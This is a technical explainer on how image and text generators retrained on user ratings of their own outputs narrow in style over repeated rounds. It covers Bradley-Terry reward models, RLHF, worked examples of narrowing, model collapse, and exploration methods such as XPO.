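# Feedback loops when creative generators learn from user ratings of their own outputs

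## How a generator comes to be trained on ratings of its own work

A generative model is a computer program that learns from a large body of examples to produce new images, music or text. Companies that offer such models to the public can see how users react to the output, such as which picture they enlarge, which song they mark as liked, or which of two story drafts they keep. Some companies use these reactions to train the next version of the model. That version learns partly from the earlier version's output, filtered by users' reactions, and users then filter its output in the same way.

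Researchers call this arrangement a self-consuming loop. Early studies looked mostly at models that retrain on their raw output, without anyone selecting from it. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) added user selection to the loop in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, reasoning that people have already sorted much of the synthetic material online before anyone trains on it. A common worry about such loops is narrowing, in which each version of the generator (the model that produces the images, music or text) has less varied output than the last. Whether narrowing happens, and what would counteract it, depends on how each step of the loop works.

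### One turn of the loop

The generator makes several outputs, and users rate them or pick among them. The company then either fits a second model to those ratings or trains the generator directly on the picked outputs. It releases a new version of the generator, which makes the next outputs for users to rate.

Midjourney, a company whose service turns written prompts into pictures, gives users four images for each prompt, according to its *Getting Started Guide*. These four are the candidates, the outputs that a user sees at one time and chooses among. In the interface that Ferbach and colleagues describe, the user then "upscales" one of them, which means asking for it at higher resolution. The click costs the company almost nothing to collect and amounts to a vote for one picture over three others. Jim Fan, an AI researcher outside the company, guessed in April 2023 that Midjourney was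 already training on these votes at a massive scale. There is better evidence that the votes shape public training data, because JourneyDB, a dataset of Midjourney images, includes only pictures that a user upscaled. Anyone who trains on it therefore trains on users' picks.

Midjourney also asks users for ratings directly. In *V7 Rating Party!* and *V8 Rating Party!*, the company invited users to a web page that shows two images at a time, where they select the more beautiful one or press "skip". The prompts behind these images come at random from the community, so users mostly rate pictures that somebody else asked for. Their votes are a different kind of evidence from upscales, because someone who wrote a prompt may upscale the only picture with the right number of horses, whether or not it is beautiful.

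A rating round is the period in which a company gathers ratings on one version before it trains the next, and Midjourney splits that period into numbered rounds. The first round before version 8 used deliberately plain and even bad images. By the third, announced in Midjourney's *V8 Rating Party*, the focus had moved from learning what is bad to learning what is good. A last round, announced under the same title, showed strongly different aesthetics to calibrate the personal profiles that adapt the model to individual users. The company then released an early public version and, in *V8 Alpha*, asked users to mark as many of their own new images as possible with "I like this image" or its opposite. According to *V8.1 is now the default model*, it switched the default from version 7 to version 8.1 after users' testing and feedback. In the release note *Version 8.2*, it thanks users for the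 ratings that made that version possible. The company can now repeat the process with ratings of images made by 8.2.

Ratings also help fill the Explore page, a public gallery, according to Midjourney's *New Style Refs and the return of free GPU hours*, which also offers free computing time to the busiest raters. Likes on that page are used as a further signal of taste, according to The Decoder's *Midjourney's new personalized image feature lets you generate images*, so some likes go to pictures that earlier raters had already favoured. The same article reports the company's explanation that when a prompt leaves details open, its algorithms fill the gaps with "preferences" of their own, which generally reflect the combined preferences and biases of the community. The resulting default look is the generator's house style. Midjourney's account is direct testimony that users' tastes influence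 this style, but it includes no measurements.

None of these announcements gives the training method, so readers have to go to the technical literature to learn how users' clicks lead to a new version.

### From comparisons to scores

In a pairwise comparison, a rater says only which of two outputs is better. Raters don't have to give grades that mean the same thing from one person, or one day, to the next. However, the comparisons don't include scores, which training usually needs.

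The usual bridge is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that each output has a hidden strength and that people's choices reflect those strengths with some noise. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two pictures, the probability that a rater picks A is

P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))] = 1 / [1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))]

Suppose A has a score of 1.5 and B a score of 0.5. The gap is 1, and the formula gives 1 / (1 + 0.368), or about 73 percent. Raising both scores by ten does not change the result, because the formula uses only the gap. The statistical survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that comparisons can identify only relative scores, so anyone fitting the model has to set the zero point by convention. A company that fits a separate model to each version's ratings therefore cannot conclude from a higher average score that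 users like the new version better, because the two scales may have different zero points.

The formula extends to more than two candidates. Under Luce's choice rule, a user who looks at four pictures picks each with probability proportional to exp(r). If one picture has a score of 1 and the other three have 0, the user picks the highest-scoring picture about 48 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent if they chose at random.

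Developers can't collect comparisons for every picture a generator might produce, so they train a reward model, a neural network that takes an output and returns a number predicting how well people will like it. For text, as the book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, they usually take an existing language model and attach a small final layer that outputs the score. They train the network on pairs in which a human chose one output and rejected the other, adjusting it to lower −log P(chosen over rejected). This penalty is about 0.31 when the chosen output scores 1 point higher than the rejected one, and about 1.31 when it scores 1 point lower. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025), a text on the type of model behind many image generators, interprets this training as moving the network's predicted win rates, over many pairs, toward the rates at which people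 chose. If raters prefer A to B in 73 of 100 comparisons, the gap between their scores settles near 1.

A like or dislike on a single image fits this scheme less well because there is no second image to compare it with. The developer has to assume a threshold above which people press "like", and that threshold may vary from user to user.

### From scores to a new version

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, uses the reward model as a stand-in for the raters. The generator makes outputs, the reward model scores them, and training adjusts the generator so that high-scoring outputs become more probable. Left at that, the generator would drift toward whatever the reward model happens to overrate. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from a starting model, and the quantity that training maximises becomes

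average reward − β × KL(new generator ‖ starting model)

KL stands for the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution differs from another. Here it is the average, over many outputs from the new generator, of the natural logarithm of a ratio: the probability the new generator gives the output divided by the probability the starting model gave it. Two identical models have a divergence of zero. The divergence grows as the new generator concentrates on things the starting model rarely made, and it is infinite if the new generator makes something the starting model could not. Omitting things the starting model made raises it less. A new version that drops half of the old repertoire and keeps the rest in proportion has a divergence of only 0.69.

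The multiplier β sets the strength of the penalty. In the best possible solution, each output's new probability is proportional to its old probability times exp(r/β). If half of a generator's pictures are glossy and half are plain, and users score the glossy ones 1 higher, the glossy share rises to 62 percent at β = 2, 73 percent at β = 1, and 88 percent at β = 0.5.

A company can also skip the scores and train the next version directly on the pictures that users picked. Ferbach and colleagues worked out that if the new version reproduces the picked pictures perfectly, an output's new probability is its old probability times a curation factor, which reflects how often that output wins against the candidates it typically meets. For the half-glossy generator with four candidates per prompt, the factor is about 1.36 for glossy pictures and 0.64 for plain ones, so one turn moves the glossy share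 from 50 to 68 percent. The factor can never exceed the number of candidates, so a small choice set limits how much an output's probability can grow in one turn.

Ferbach and colleagues show that, as the number of candidates grows without limit, t rounds of retraining on picks give the same result as a single run of RLHF from the first version with β = 1/t. Each extra round therefore has the same effect as loosening the penalty, without anyone changing a setting. The equivalence assumes that users' taste stays fixed and that the generator trains only on picks, and real platforms meet neither condition exactly. Midjourney called version 8 an entirely new model, which suggests that more than the previous version's popular pictures went into it.

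### What ratings can reach

Both formulas multiply an output's old probability by some factor, so an output with zero probability stays at zero. The set of outputs that a generator produces with more than zero probability is its support, and neither retraining on picks nor RLHF with a KL penalty can add to it. If no version ever draws in the manner of a woodcut, no user can vote for woodcuts. A real image generator seldom gives any picture a probability of exactly zero, so the practical limit is rarity. A style that turns up once in a million images will hardly ever appear among four candidates, so the ratings will show almost nothing about whether users like it. Ferbach and colleagues also analyse a loop that mixes reference data, meaning human-made work or outputs of the first model, into each round. This can restore outputs that the loop has lost, even if their probability has fallen to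 zero.

Ratings are on-policy when the rated outputs came from the version that the company is now training or judging, and off-policy when they came from another version. Users who marked their own images in the version 8 alpha gave on-policy ratings for that alpha. The pair rankings before the release were off-policy for the released model, since Midjourney warned that the images were "NOT representative of the new model". On-policy ratings become off-policy once training changes the generator.

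Training a generator on ratings of its own outputs is ordinary practice. According to *The Principles of Diffusion Models*, preference pairs may come from snapshots of a model at different stages of training. *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) uses separate symbols for the model that produced the rated outputs and the starting model in the KL penalty, since they need not be the same model.

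### Selection, distribution shift and performative effects

At least three different processes could cause glossy pictures to make up a larger share of what users pick after a release, so the increase alone doesn't show that users have come to like gloss more. Discussions of feedback loops often don't distinguish between these processes.

Selection is the shift of probability toward what people already like. In the example above, the glossy share of the generator's output rose from 50 to 68 percent while every user's taste stayed the same. In the next round, the same users will pick glossy pictures more often because more of the candidates are glossy. Every rating is accurate, so collecting more would only measure the preference more precisely. To change the outcome, a company has to change how strongly the ratings affect the update, what other material enters training, or which candidates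 people see.

Distribution shift is a difference between the outputs that users rated and the outputs to which the reward model is applied. For example, Midjourney explained in *High-res rating* that it had never held a ranking party at full 2K resolution, and asked users to rank "raw" images at that size so that it could tune versions 8.1 and 8.2. A reward model trained only on smaller images has to extrapolate when it scores skin texture or fine grain at 2K. The natural fix is to collect ratings of the new kind of output. Off-policy data do not always have this problem. If two versions produce similar landscapes, landscape ratings collected for the earlier version may still work well for the later one.

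Performative effects are changes in users' behaviour or taste that the release itself causes. Changes in behaviour are easier to see. Midjourney told users that version 8 might need new prompting styles, as The Decoder's *Midjourney V8 rolls out with 5x faster generation* also reported. People who learn to write longer prompts get different pictures, and since rating parties draw on community prompts, the new habit can affect the next round of ratings. An example of a change in taste would be a user who, after six months of glossy portraits, begins to think a plain one looks unfinished.

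Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, model selection and changing taste with separate equations. The first reweights the generator according to users' picks. The second moves users' preferences a fraction of the way toward the average features of the generator's current outputs. If that fraction is zero, only selection remains. To support the assumption that it is above zero, they cite evidence that AI assistance changes the tone and vocabulary of people's writing, that biased writing assistants shift opinions, and that AI-assisted work becomes more alike. These findings make drift in preferences plausible, but they concern what people produce and believe rather than which pictures they find beautiful.

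New ratings do not correct for a change in users' taste, because they reflect the new taste. To detect the change, a company has to compare its users' ratings with those of people who have not used the release, or with ratings from before it. A company worried about distribution shift may discard its old ratings as stale, but it then loses its only record of what users liked before the release. If it keeps the old pictures and their ratings, and has comparable users rate the pictures again, it can at least tell whether the pictures or the users' tastes changed.

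## Predicting how fast repeated selection narrows the mix

Suppose that users' taste never changes, that a company trains each version of its generator only on the outputs users picked, and that each version reproduces those picks perfectly. Under these idealised conditions, we can calculate each style's share after any number of rating rounds. Ferbach and colleagues proved the main results, starting from Luce's choice rule, where r is a candidate's reward, or score.

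### From one pick to the next model

Let p(x) be the probability that the current generator makes output x, and let K be the number of candidates. If x appears alongside rivals y1, y2 and so on, the user picks it with probability

exp(r(x)) / [exp(r(x)) + exp(r(y1)) + exp(r(y2)) + …]

The output could have appeared in any of the K positions. Its chance of becoming the pick is therefore K times p(x) times the average of this fraction over all the rivals it might meet. A generator that learns perfectly from the picks gives x exactly that probability, so

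new p(x) = p(x) × H(x)

where the curation factor H(x) is K times the average fraction. An output with a factor of 1 keeps its share.

H(x) is awkward to compute because the rivals come from the generator and change along with it. With many candidates it becomes simple. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by K turns the bottom into the average of exp(r) over the candidates on show. As K grows, that average settles at the generator's overall average, which leaves

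new p(x) = p(x) × exp(r(x)) / average of exp(r)

Each round multiplies every output's probability by exp(r), then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. After t rounds the multiplier is exp(t × r), the same as in a single run of RLHF with β = 1/t. Running RLHF ten times with β = 1, each time starting from the latest model, therefore produces the same output probabilities as running it once with β = 0.1.

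### Three styles over ten rounds

Suppose a hypothetical generator makes glossy pictures 50 percent of the time, painterly ones 30 percent and odd ones 20 percent when the prompt leaves the style open. Their rewards are 0.5, 0.2 and 0. These preferences are mild, since in a direct comparison users would pick glossy over odd 62 percent of the time and glossy over painterly 57 percent.

With many candidates, the first round multiplies the shares by 1.65, 1.22 and 1. The products are 0.824, 0.366 and 0.200, and dividing them by their sum gives the second row of this table.

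| Rounds completed | Glossy (%) | Painterly (%) | Odd (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0 | 30.0 | 20.0 |
| 1 | 59.3 | 26.3 | 14.4 |
| 2 | 67.7 | 22.3 | 10.0 |
| 3 | 75.0 | 18.3 | 6.7 |
| 5 | 85.7 | 11.5 | 2.8 |
| 10 | 96.8 | 2.9 | 0.3 |

The ratio of two styles is easier to forecast than their shares. Each round multiplies the ratio of glossy to odd pictures by exp(0.5), or 1.65. This is also the ratio of glossy wins to odd wins in direct comparisons (62 to 38), so a company that knows how often users prefer one style to another can estimate how fast the ratio will grow. The number of rounds it takes to grow tenfold is about 2.3 divided by the reward gap, which gives 4.6 rounds for glossy against odd and 7.7 for glossy against painterly.

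By round ten, the odd style is disappearing faster than in any earlier round, losing 39 percent of its remaining share compared with 28 percent in the first. Someone who tracked only the glossy share might miss this and think the narrowing had nearly stopped, since glossy has little left to gain.

The mix narrows more slowly when users choose from fewer candidates. With K = 2, both pictures have the same style in 38 percent of pairs, and in those pairs the user's pick can't shift the mix. A glossy picture is paired with another glossy one half the time, for a factor of 1. Its factor is 1.149 against a painterly picture and 1.245 against an odd one. Weighting these factors by how often each pairing occurs gives 1.094, which raises the glossy share to about 54.7 percent. The share reaches about 57.0 percent with four candidates and 59.3 percent with many.

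Pairwise selection narrows the mix more slowly, but towards the same result. Ten rounds of pairwise picks leave 86.2 percent glossy, 11.4 percent painterly and 2.4 percent odd, roughly the same mix as five rounds with many candidates. Wei and colleagues prove that for any K of at least 2, each round shrinks the ratio of a less-liked output to a better-liked one by at least a fixed fraction. This bound is very conservative. With K = 2, it guarantees that the ratio of odd to glossy falls by at least about 5 percent per round, but the ratio actually falls by about 22 percent in the first round.

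### Where the loop ends

Ferbach and colleagues also worked out how much users gain from each round. They measure the generator's appeal by its average exp(r). Within one set of candidates, the expected exp(r) of the pick exceeds the plain average of the set by an amount that grows with the squared differences between candidates. If users like all the candidates equally, picking achieves nothing. Averaging over all possible sets gives

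gain in average exp(r) ≥ [(K − 1)/K] × variance of exp(r) / highest exp(r)

Some inequality signs in the paper's printed proof are reversed, but the result holds. The fraction (K − 1)/K is one half for pairs and three quarters for sets of four, close to the slowdown in the three-style example.

With many candidates, the gain is exactly the variance divided by the average. *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* (Zhao, Fu and Pham, 2025) proves the corresponding lower bound for raters who differ from one another. For the three styles, the gain is 0.052 in the first round and 0.004 in the eleventh. Users therefore get most of the benefit early, while the less-liked styles continue to disappear.

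The average of exp(r) cannot exceed its maximum, so the total gain over all rounds is finite and the variance must shrink toward zero. The loop stops changing the mix only when users like everything the generator makes equally well.

The pictures that remain can still differ from one another. Two outputs that users like equally have the same reward and therefore always get the same curation factor, so their ratio never changes. If the first model made three glossy portraits for every two glossy landscapes, and users had no preference between them, the last model would do the same. If users liked painterly pictures as much as glossy ones, the two styles would end at 37.5 and 62.5 percent, still in their original ratio of three to five. Ferbach and colleagues prove that the loop converges to the first model restricted to its best-liked outputs, provided that the first model gives those outputs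 nonzero probability.

"Best-liked" here means the best-liked of what the first model could already make. Selection can't add new kinds of output, so if users like woodcuts most but the first model never makes one, the loop will settle on glossy pictures and the average reward will appear to be at its maximum.

In practice, the same can happen to a rare style. Suppose the first model makes one woodcut per million pictures and users would give woodcuts a reward of 2. In theory, with many candidates, woodcuts overtake glossy pictures in the ninth round. But if the company trains the second version on 10,000 picks, those picks have about a 95 percent chance of containing no woodcuts. The second version then has no woodcuts to learn from, and the loop may well settle on the best of the common styles.

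### Airplanes and confident classifiers

Ferbach and colleagues first checked the predicted limit on artificial data. They trained a small diffusion model on points in eight clusters, with a reward that was constant near the centre of one cluster and fell with distance beyond that. Within five rounds of pairwise selection, the generated points gathered in the favoured cluster. The constant region was meant to keep them from collapsing further to a single point.

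A test on pictures used CIFAR-10, a public collection of small images in ten classes such as airplanes, cats and trucks. It started with a generator trained on the collection's 50,000 training images. In each of ten rounds, the generator made 50,000 new images, simulated users choosing among candidates kept 2,500 of them, and the generator trained on those alone. An image classifier with about 92 percent accuracy on test images stood in for the users.

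In one run, the reward was five times the classifier's probability that an image showed an airplane. The average reward rose steadily, and the output collapsed to airplanes. The run supports the predicted direction and end point, but it doesn't show how fast the mix would narrow with human users. At a reward gap of 5, the simulated user picks a clear airplane over a clear cat about 148 times as often as the reverse. With many candidates, one round at that gap shifts the ratio as much as ten rounds at the gap of 0.5 between glossy and odd.

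In another run, closer to what a platform might do by accident, the reward depended only on how confident the classifier was, whatever the class. The classes still grew more and more unequal, because the classifier's confidence varies from class to class. Even small differences in confidence can have this effect. Ferbach and colleagues multiplied confidence by 15, so a class with an average confidence of 0.95 would have an average reward about 0.75 higher than a class with 0.90. If every image had its class's average reward, the ratio between the two classes would roughly double each round. Three repeats of this experiment gave similar curves.

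Precision, the share of generated images that resemble real ones, went up in both runs, so the individual images did not obviously get worse. But the Fréchet inception distance, which compares the whole set of generated images with the real set, got much worse, and Ferbach and colleagues attribute this mostly to the unequal classes. A company that asks raters only about picture quality could similarly lose subjects that its generator draws badly.

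### How far the assumptions hold

The assumption of perfect learning is the easiest to test. Wei and colleagues ran a newer CIFAR-10 loop in which the generator made 10,000 candidates per round and trained for 1,000 steps on 5,000 selected images. When the simulated users initially preferred airplanes, the airplane share rose from about 10 percent to over 95 percent in 20 rounds. When they initially preferred cats, cats became dominant instead. The reward gap was again about 5, for which the many-candidate formula predicts 94 percent airplanes after a single round. The actual loop appears to have been slower, possibly because 1,000 airplanes among 10,000 candidates can fill only a fifth of the 5,000 training places unless images are repeated. A short training run may also move the generator only part of the way toward the selected images. The formula therefore works better as an upper estimate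 of speed for common styles, though very rare styles can vanish sooner than it predicts.

The derivation also assumes a single reward for all prompts. Zhao and colleagues point out that if the reward depends on the prompt, the results apply to each prompt separately. Suppose users prefer glossy portraits but painterly fairy-tale scenes. The generator will end up making only glossy portraits and only painterly fairy-tale scenes. If half the prompts are of each kind, the platform's total output will stay evenly split between the two styles, even though each user sees only one style per prompt. A reward that ignores the prompt would instead push the generator toward the same style for every prompt.

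Disagreement among raters doesn't prevent the narrowing in Zhao and colleagues' model. When they add random variation to the rewards, the loop still converges on whatever has the highest average exp(reward). Because the exponential gives extra weight to high scores, this average favours divisive outputs. With many candidates, a style that half the raters score at 1 and half at −1 does as well as one that everyone scores at about 0.43. But the model draws the variation separately for each candidate, as if a different person judged each picture. On a real platform, a single user with settled tastes judges all four pictures, so the advantage for divisive styles may be smaller.

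Zhao and colleagues also prove that tiny errors in the reward can completely change the final outcome. If glossy has a true reward of 0.50 and painterly 0.49, an error of 0.02 is enough to make the loop end with only painterly pictures. But this result describes the limit after infinitely many rounds. At a gap of 0.01, the ratio between the styles changes by about 1 percent per round and takes about 230 rounds to change tenfold. For a company that releases ten versions, large gaps therefore matter more than near-ties.

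Users are rarely the only ones who select outputs. The company may discard some before anyone sees them. Falahati, Amiri and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Game*, model a loop in which the owner of the generator selects first and the public selects afterward, with the same curation factor for each. If some outputs are the favourites of both, only those survive and everything else decays exponentially, so agreement between owner and public doesn't protect variety.

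Falahati and colleagues conclude that if the owner and the public share no favourites, the owner's favourites survive and the public only chooses among them. This conclusion is less secure, because when both selections shape each round's training data and both have many candidates, together they multiply each output's probability by exp(owner's reward + public's reward). The output with the highest total reward survives, and it may be a compromise that is nobody's favourite. Their experiment with GPT-2, a small language model, doesn't settle the question. The model's responses ended at around four words when the public wanted five or six, but the paper gives the owner's preferred length as one to three words in one place and three to four in another, so four words could be either a compromise or one of the owner's favourites.

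No platform is fully closed to outside material, and mixing other data into each round changes where the loop ends. That data may itself come from a generator with its own users. *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (2026) describes experiments with two image generators that trained partly on each other's outputs, with rewards based on warm or cool tones. Stronger selection for one generator raised its own reward but lowered the other's. In some settings, a growing share of the images turned into blurry fields of nearly uniform color. A company's average reward can thus fall even though its own users rate consistently, because another company's users are selecting for something else.

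The assumption that taste stays fixed may matter most over many rounds. In Wei and colleagues' model, preferences drift toward whatever the generator makes, so an early lead can determine which style dominates.

### Collapse without any selection

A generator can also lose variety without any selection, a process researchers call model collapse. The best-known account is *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, by Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024). Each version trains on a finite sample of the previous version's output, rare items drop out by chance, and the loop cannot recover them. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) explains that the model takes a random walk whose steps shrink as the samples grow, and that it would not move at all with infinite samples. Selection, by contrast, raises the glossy share in the three-style example however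 much data the company collects. According to Borkar (2025), in *A theoretical basis for model collapse in recursive training*, the long-run behaviour of an unselected loop also depends on whether even a minor outside source contributes samples.

Selection can eliminate a style much faster than training on unselected outputs does. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024) show in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* that the number of rounds needed to forget an item is roughly proportional to how often it occurred in the original data. If a company trains each version on 10,000 unselected pictures, of which 2,000 are odd at the start, the odd style has at least a 63 percent chance of surviving 2,000 rounds. Its expected share stays at 20 percent, although its actual share varies randomly. With selection and many candidates, the odd style falls below one picture in 10,000 after 17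 rounds.

These slow rates apply to simple models that sample faithfully. In *Large Language Models Suffer From Their Own Output*, Briesch, Sobania and Rothlauf (2023) trained a small language model on 10,000 logical expressions, then repeatedly retrained it from scratch on 10,000 expressions it had generated, with no selection by users. Its output collapsed to a single point by generation 39. They sampled at a temperature of 0.8, which makes likely words even likelier and may account for part of the speed. Such a setting acts as a form of selection, so a platform that uses it can narrow its output before any user gives feedback.

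## Choosing which outputs raters compare, and whether exploration helps

Users can only pick from the pictures they are shown, so when a style becomes rare, the company also gets less evidence about whether people like it. The table shows this for the odd style in the three-style example by giving the number of four-picture grids at each stage that would include at least one odd picture.

| Rounds completed | Odd share of output (%) | Grids with an odd picture, per 10,000 |
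|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.0 | 5,904 |
| 5 | 2.8 | 1,079 |
| 10 | 0.3 | 104 |

After ten rounds, users would pick the odd picture in about 18 of those 104 grids, compared with about 26 if they liked every style equally. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in ten, so even 10,000 grids leave some doubt about whether users like odd pictures less. The company would learn even less about minority tastes. If one user in twenty loved the odd style, only about five of the 104 grids would reach such a user. A style that turns up once in a million pictures has a 4 percent chance of appearing anywhere in the 10,000 grids.

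The usual remedy is exploration, which means showing raters outputs that the current model rarely produces or that the reward model can't yet score reliably.

### Making the candidates differ

The easiest way to get more variety is to sample from the current generator with more randomness. But a language model applies randomness to each word, and many different wordings can express the same attitude, so more randomness can change the wording without changing the attitude. The method would work fairly well if the randomness applied to whole styles. Doubling the sampling temperature would then replace each style's share with its square root, rescaled so that the shares add up to 1. After round ten, that would raise the odd share from 0.3 to 4.2 percent and put an odd picture in about 16 percent of grids.

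Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, compared the values people prefer with those language models express when answering everyday prompts, such as requests for travel tips or writing help. One scale ran from secular to traditional values, and another from self-expression to "survival" values, which put economic and physical security first. They asked 15,000 people in five countries to choose among four answers per prompt, three of them curated to differ in values. People's preferences varied widely within every country. But the English answers of 21 language models nearly all leaned secular and self-expressive, and their range covered only 41 percent of people's preference scores.

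Sets of four answers from the same model were nearly as uniform. On average, 15 percent of sets included at least one traditional answer, and 30 percent included at least one survival-oriented answer. Raising the temperature from 0 to 0.5 and then to 1 didn't reliably widen the range of answers. An image generator may have the same problem. Extra randomness might move the horse to the other side of the field but leave the image just as glossy.

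Zhang and colleagues' alternative is negatively correlated sampling, in which each answer in a set makes similar answers less likely to appear in it. They implemented it by prompting one model to "Generate four responses that represent diverse values." The prompt names no particular values, yet coverage of traditional values rose from 15 to 60 percent and coverage of survival values from 30 to 53 percent. The models could evidently already produce such answers but seldom did so by default.

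Zhang and colleagues then tested whether the wider sets help a model learn what raters want. They trained models on the answers that an automated judge picked as closer to a chosen value. Models trained on ordinary candidates beat the originals at expressing that value only about as often as expected by chance. Those trained on negatively correlated candidates won about 70 to 90 percent of the time. Because the same judge labelled the training data and scored the results, this is a fair test of what the candidates allow a model to learn, but it doesn't show that human users would prefer the new models.

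In this experiment, negatively correlated answers from a single model were much better for learning the target values than ordinary answers from 21 models. Adding candidates from other companies' generators to the grid brings in little that is new if those generators have much the same house style.

Zhang and colleagues used the method to collect Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people. In the first turn of each conversation, raters saw three deliberately varied answers and one default answer, which allows comparison with what users would normally get. An image company could do the same by generating three pictures from an open prompt with a different style instruction added each time, and a fourth from the prompt alone.

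### Reserving a place for older or outside work

A company can also reserve some places in its grids for pictures that the current generator didn't make. Suppose that after ten rounds it puts a picture from the first version into one in ten of its grids, which replaces only 1,000 of the 40,000 pictures in 10,000 grids. The first version made odd pictures 20 percent of the time, so the number of grids with an odd picture rises from 104 to about 300.

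Older versions can bring back a style that the loop has lost, but if the first version never made woodcuts, only human work or another generator can supply them. With any of these sources, raters may react to something other than style. An old picture may lose because its hands have six fingers, and a human painting may win because it follows the prompt better. The company would then draw the wrong conclusion about painterly pictures in general.

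Reserved places can also affect the mix directly if the company trains on the picks from them. Suppose the first version supplies a quarter of all candidates in every round, and users choose among many candidates. The odd share then settles near 7 percent instead of falling toward zero, because the company keeps putting some of the odd style back as users' ratings push it down.

### Asking questions with uncertain answers

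A company can waste ratings by pairing pictures badly, even when it has a wide range to choose from. In 2024, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern ranked 5,445 pairs of Midjourney images in about a week to train a personal taste profile. The profile visibly reduced the default Midjourney look, with its many colours and single centred figures, but Gwern felt that the ratings added very little after about the first 400.

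Many images were near-repeats, such as interiors, food and glossy marketing pictures. Some images came back several times, and others were malformed. Swimsuit photographs kept appearing every few comparisons, long after it was clear that Gwern disliked them. The pairs were also badly matched. If a rater prefers an abstract painting to a photograph of a swimsuit model, the reason could be the medium, the subject, the colours or a flaw in the photo. Gwern recommends pairs that are as similar as possible except in their aesthetics.

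This advice is compatible with Zhang and colleagues' use of deliberately different candidates, because their four answers all respond to the same prompt. For images, a company could keep the subject and composition roughly constant and vary the style. It would learn more about which style raters prefer by showing them a glossy and a painterly picture of the same harbour than by showing them a glossy picture of a harbour and a painterly picture of a dog.

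Gwern also gives a calculation of how much a comparison can tell the company. Information theory measures the unpredictability of an answer in bits. If p is the predicted probability that the rater picks A, the expected information is

−p log₂(p) − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

The answer to a 50:50 comparison gives exactly 1 bit of information, about three and a half times the 0.286 bits that a 95:5 comparison gives on average. Gwern thought that a preference model should by then have been able to predict more than 95 percent of the answers, and guessed that 50 well-chosen comparisons might improve the profile more than 1,500 of the ones being offered.

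The formula gives an upper limit on what the company learns about a user's taste, because an answer can be unpredictable for other reasons. If the company already knows that a user likes two pictures equally, the next pick is 50:50 and the formula gives 1 bit, but the company learns nothing about the user's taste. Now suppose the company knows that a user would pick one picture 95 percent of the time, but considers A and B equally likely to be that picture. The prediction is again 50:50, but this time the answer yields about 0.71 bits about the user's taste, which is the 1 bit of unpredictability minus the 0.29 bits that would remain if the taste were known.

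A company therefore has to tell whether it lacks data on users' preferences or users simply have no preference, and a single reward model can't do this reliably. One approach is to fit several reward models to different samples of the ratings and look for pairs of outputs on which their predictions disagree. This can fail for a style that no rater has seen, because all the models may extrapolate in the same way and agree on a wrong score, so raters still need to see some randomly chosen or outside material.

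Gwern's account describes one enthusiast's experience, more with personal profiles than with the main model. Another user replied that a profile built from about 2,000 rankings had captured some of their key tastes, although they would never have wanted to generate most of the images. Gwern's calculation also leaves out that random pairs show how the community rates typical output, which unusually hard pairs do not.

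### Training the generator to explore

Besides choosing the candidates, the company can change the training method so that the generator itself produces unfamiliar outputs. *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2024) introduces such a method, XPO, for language models.

XPO modifies direct preference optimisation, or DPO, which trains a generator on comparisons without fitting a separate reward model. DPO reverses the formula for the best solution to RLHF, so that a model's probabilities imply a score for each output. If p(x) is the probability under the model in training and q(x) the probability under the starting model, the implied score gap between A and B is

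gap = β log[p(A)/q(A)] − β log[p(B)/q(B)]

DPO puts this gap into the Bradley-Terry formula and adjusts the model until the implied scores predict which responses raters chose.

In online DPO, the current model makes both responses in each new pair. Xie and colleagues prove that this can fail badly when the starting model rarely makes the better response. Their example has only two possible responses and β below about 0.087. Raters would recognise the better response immediately, but they hardly ever see it. As a result, with some fixed probability, every version of the model stays well short of the best achievable result for up to ½ × exp(1/(8β)) comparisons, which is about 260 at β = 0.02 and about 134,000 at β = 0.01.

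XPO makes two changes. It takes one response in each pair from the current model and the other from the starting model. It also adds a term to what training minimises:

total = DPO penalties + α × sum of log p(y)

Here y runs over the responses that the starting model contributed to the comparisons. The model can reduce the extra term by giving those familiar responses less probability, which leaves more for unfamiliar ones. The setting α controls the strength of this push, and α = 0 removes it. Researchers call the principle optimism because it treats poorly known options as if they might be good. Trying these options either raises the ratings or shows that the options are bad.

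Xie and colleagues prove that the number of comparisons XPO needs to come within ε of the best result grows roughly as C × log(N)/ε². N is the number of models that training could choose from, and C measures how hard it is for a single fixed mix of outputs to cover everything those models might produce. The guarantee has no exp(1/β) term, so it avoids the failure in the two-response example. It also holds if the second response comes from a randomly chosen earlier version, which gives some theoretical support for reserving places for older work.

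The guarantee assumes that training finds the exact minimum, which becomes harder as β shrinks. It also includes a factor that grows exponentially with the range of the rewards. More important for creative generators, it requires a limit on the ratio between any model's probability for an output and the starting model's. An output with zero probability under the starting model would make that ratio infinite. The guarantee therefore covers only outputs that the starting model could make, however rarely, such as the one-in-a-million woodcut, even though Xie and colleagues describe XPO as exploring outside that model's support.

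Xie and colleagues ran a small experiment, training an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model for three rounds with an automated preference model in place of human raters. XPO scored 29.4 and 27.2 on two chat benchmarks, while DPO without the bonus scored 27.3 and 24.9. They warn that repeating a training run with a different random seed can change such scores by 3 to 4 points, so the gains may be noise. Two other groups published similar exploration bonuses at about the same time and also reported benefits. None of these benchmarks measures whether stories or pictures become more varied.

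### What exploration does to the mix

XPO's guarantee is about reaching the best-rated result under the KL penalty, and that result can be very narrow. In the three-style example with β = 0.1, the best result is the same almost entirely glossy mix that ten rounds of selection produce. A company that explored perfectly would still arrive at it, because raters had seen odd pictures from the start and liked them less, and more comparisons would only confirm that preference.

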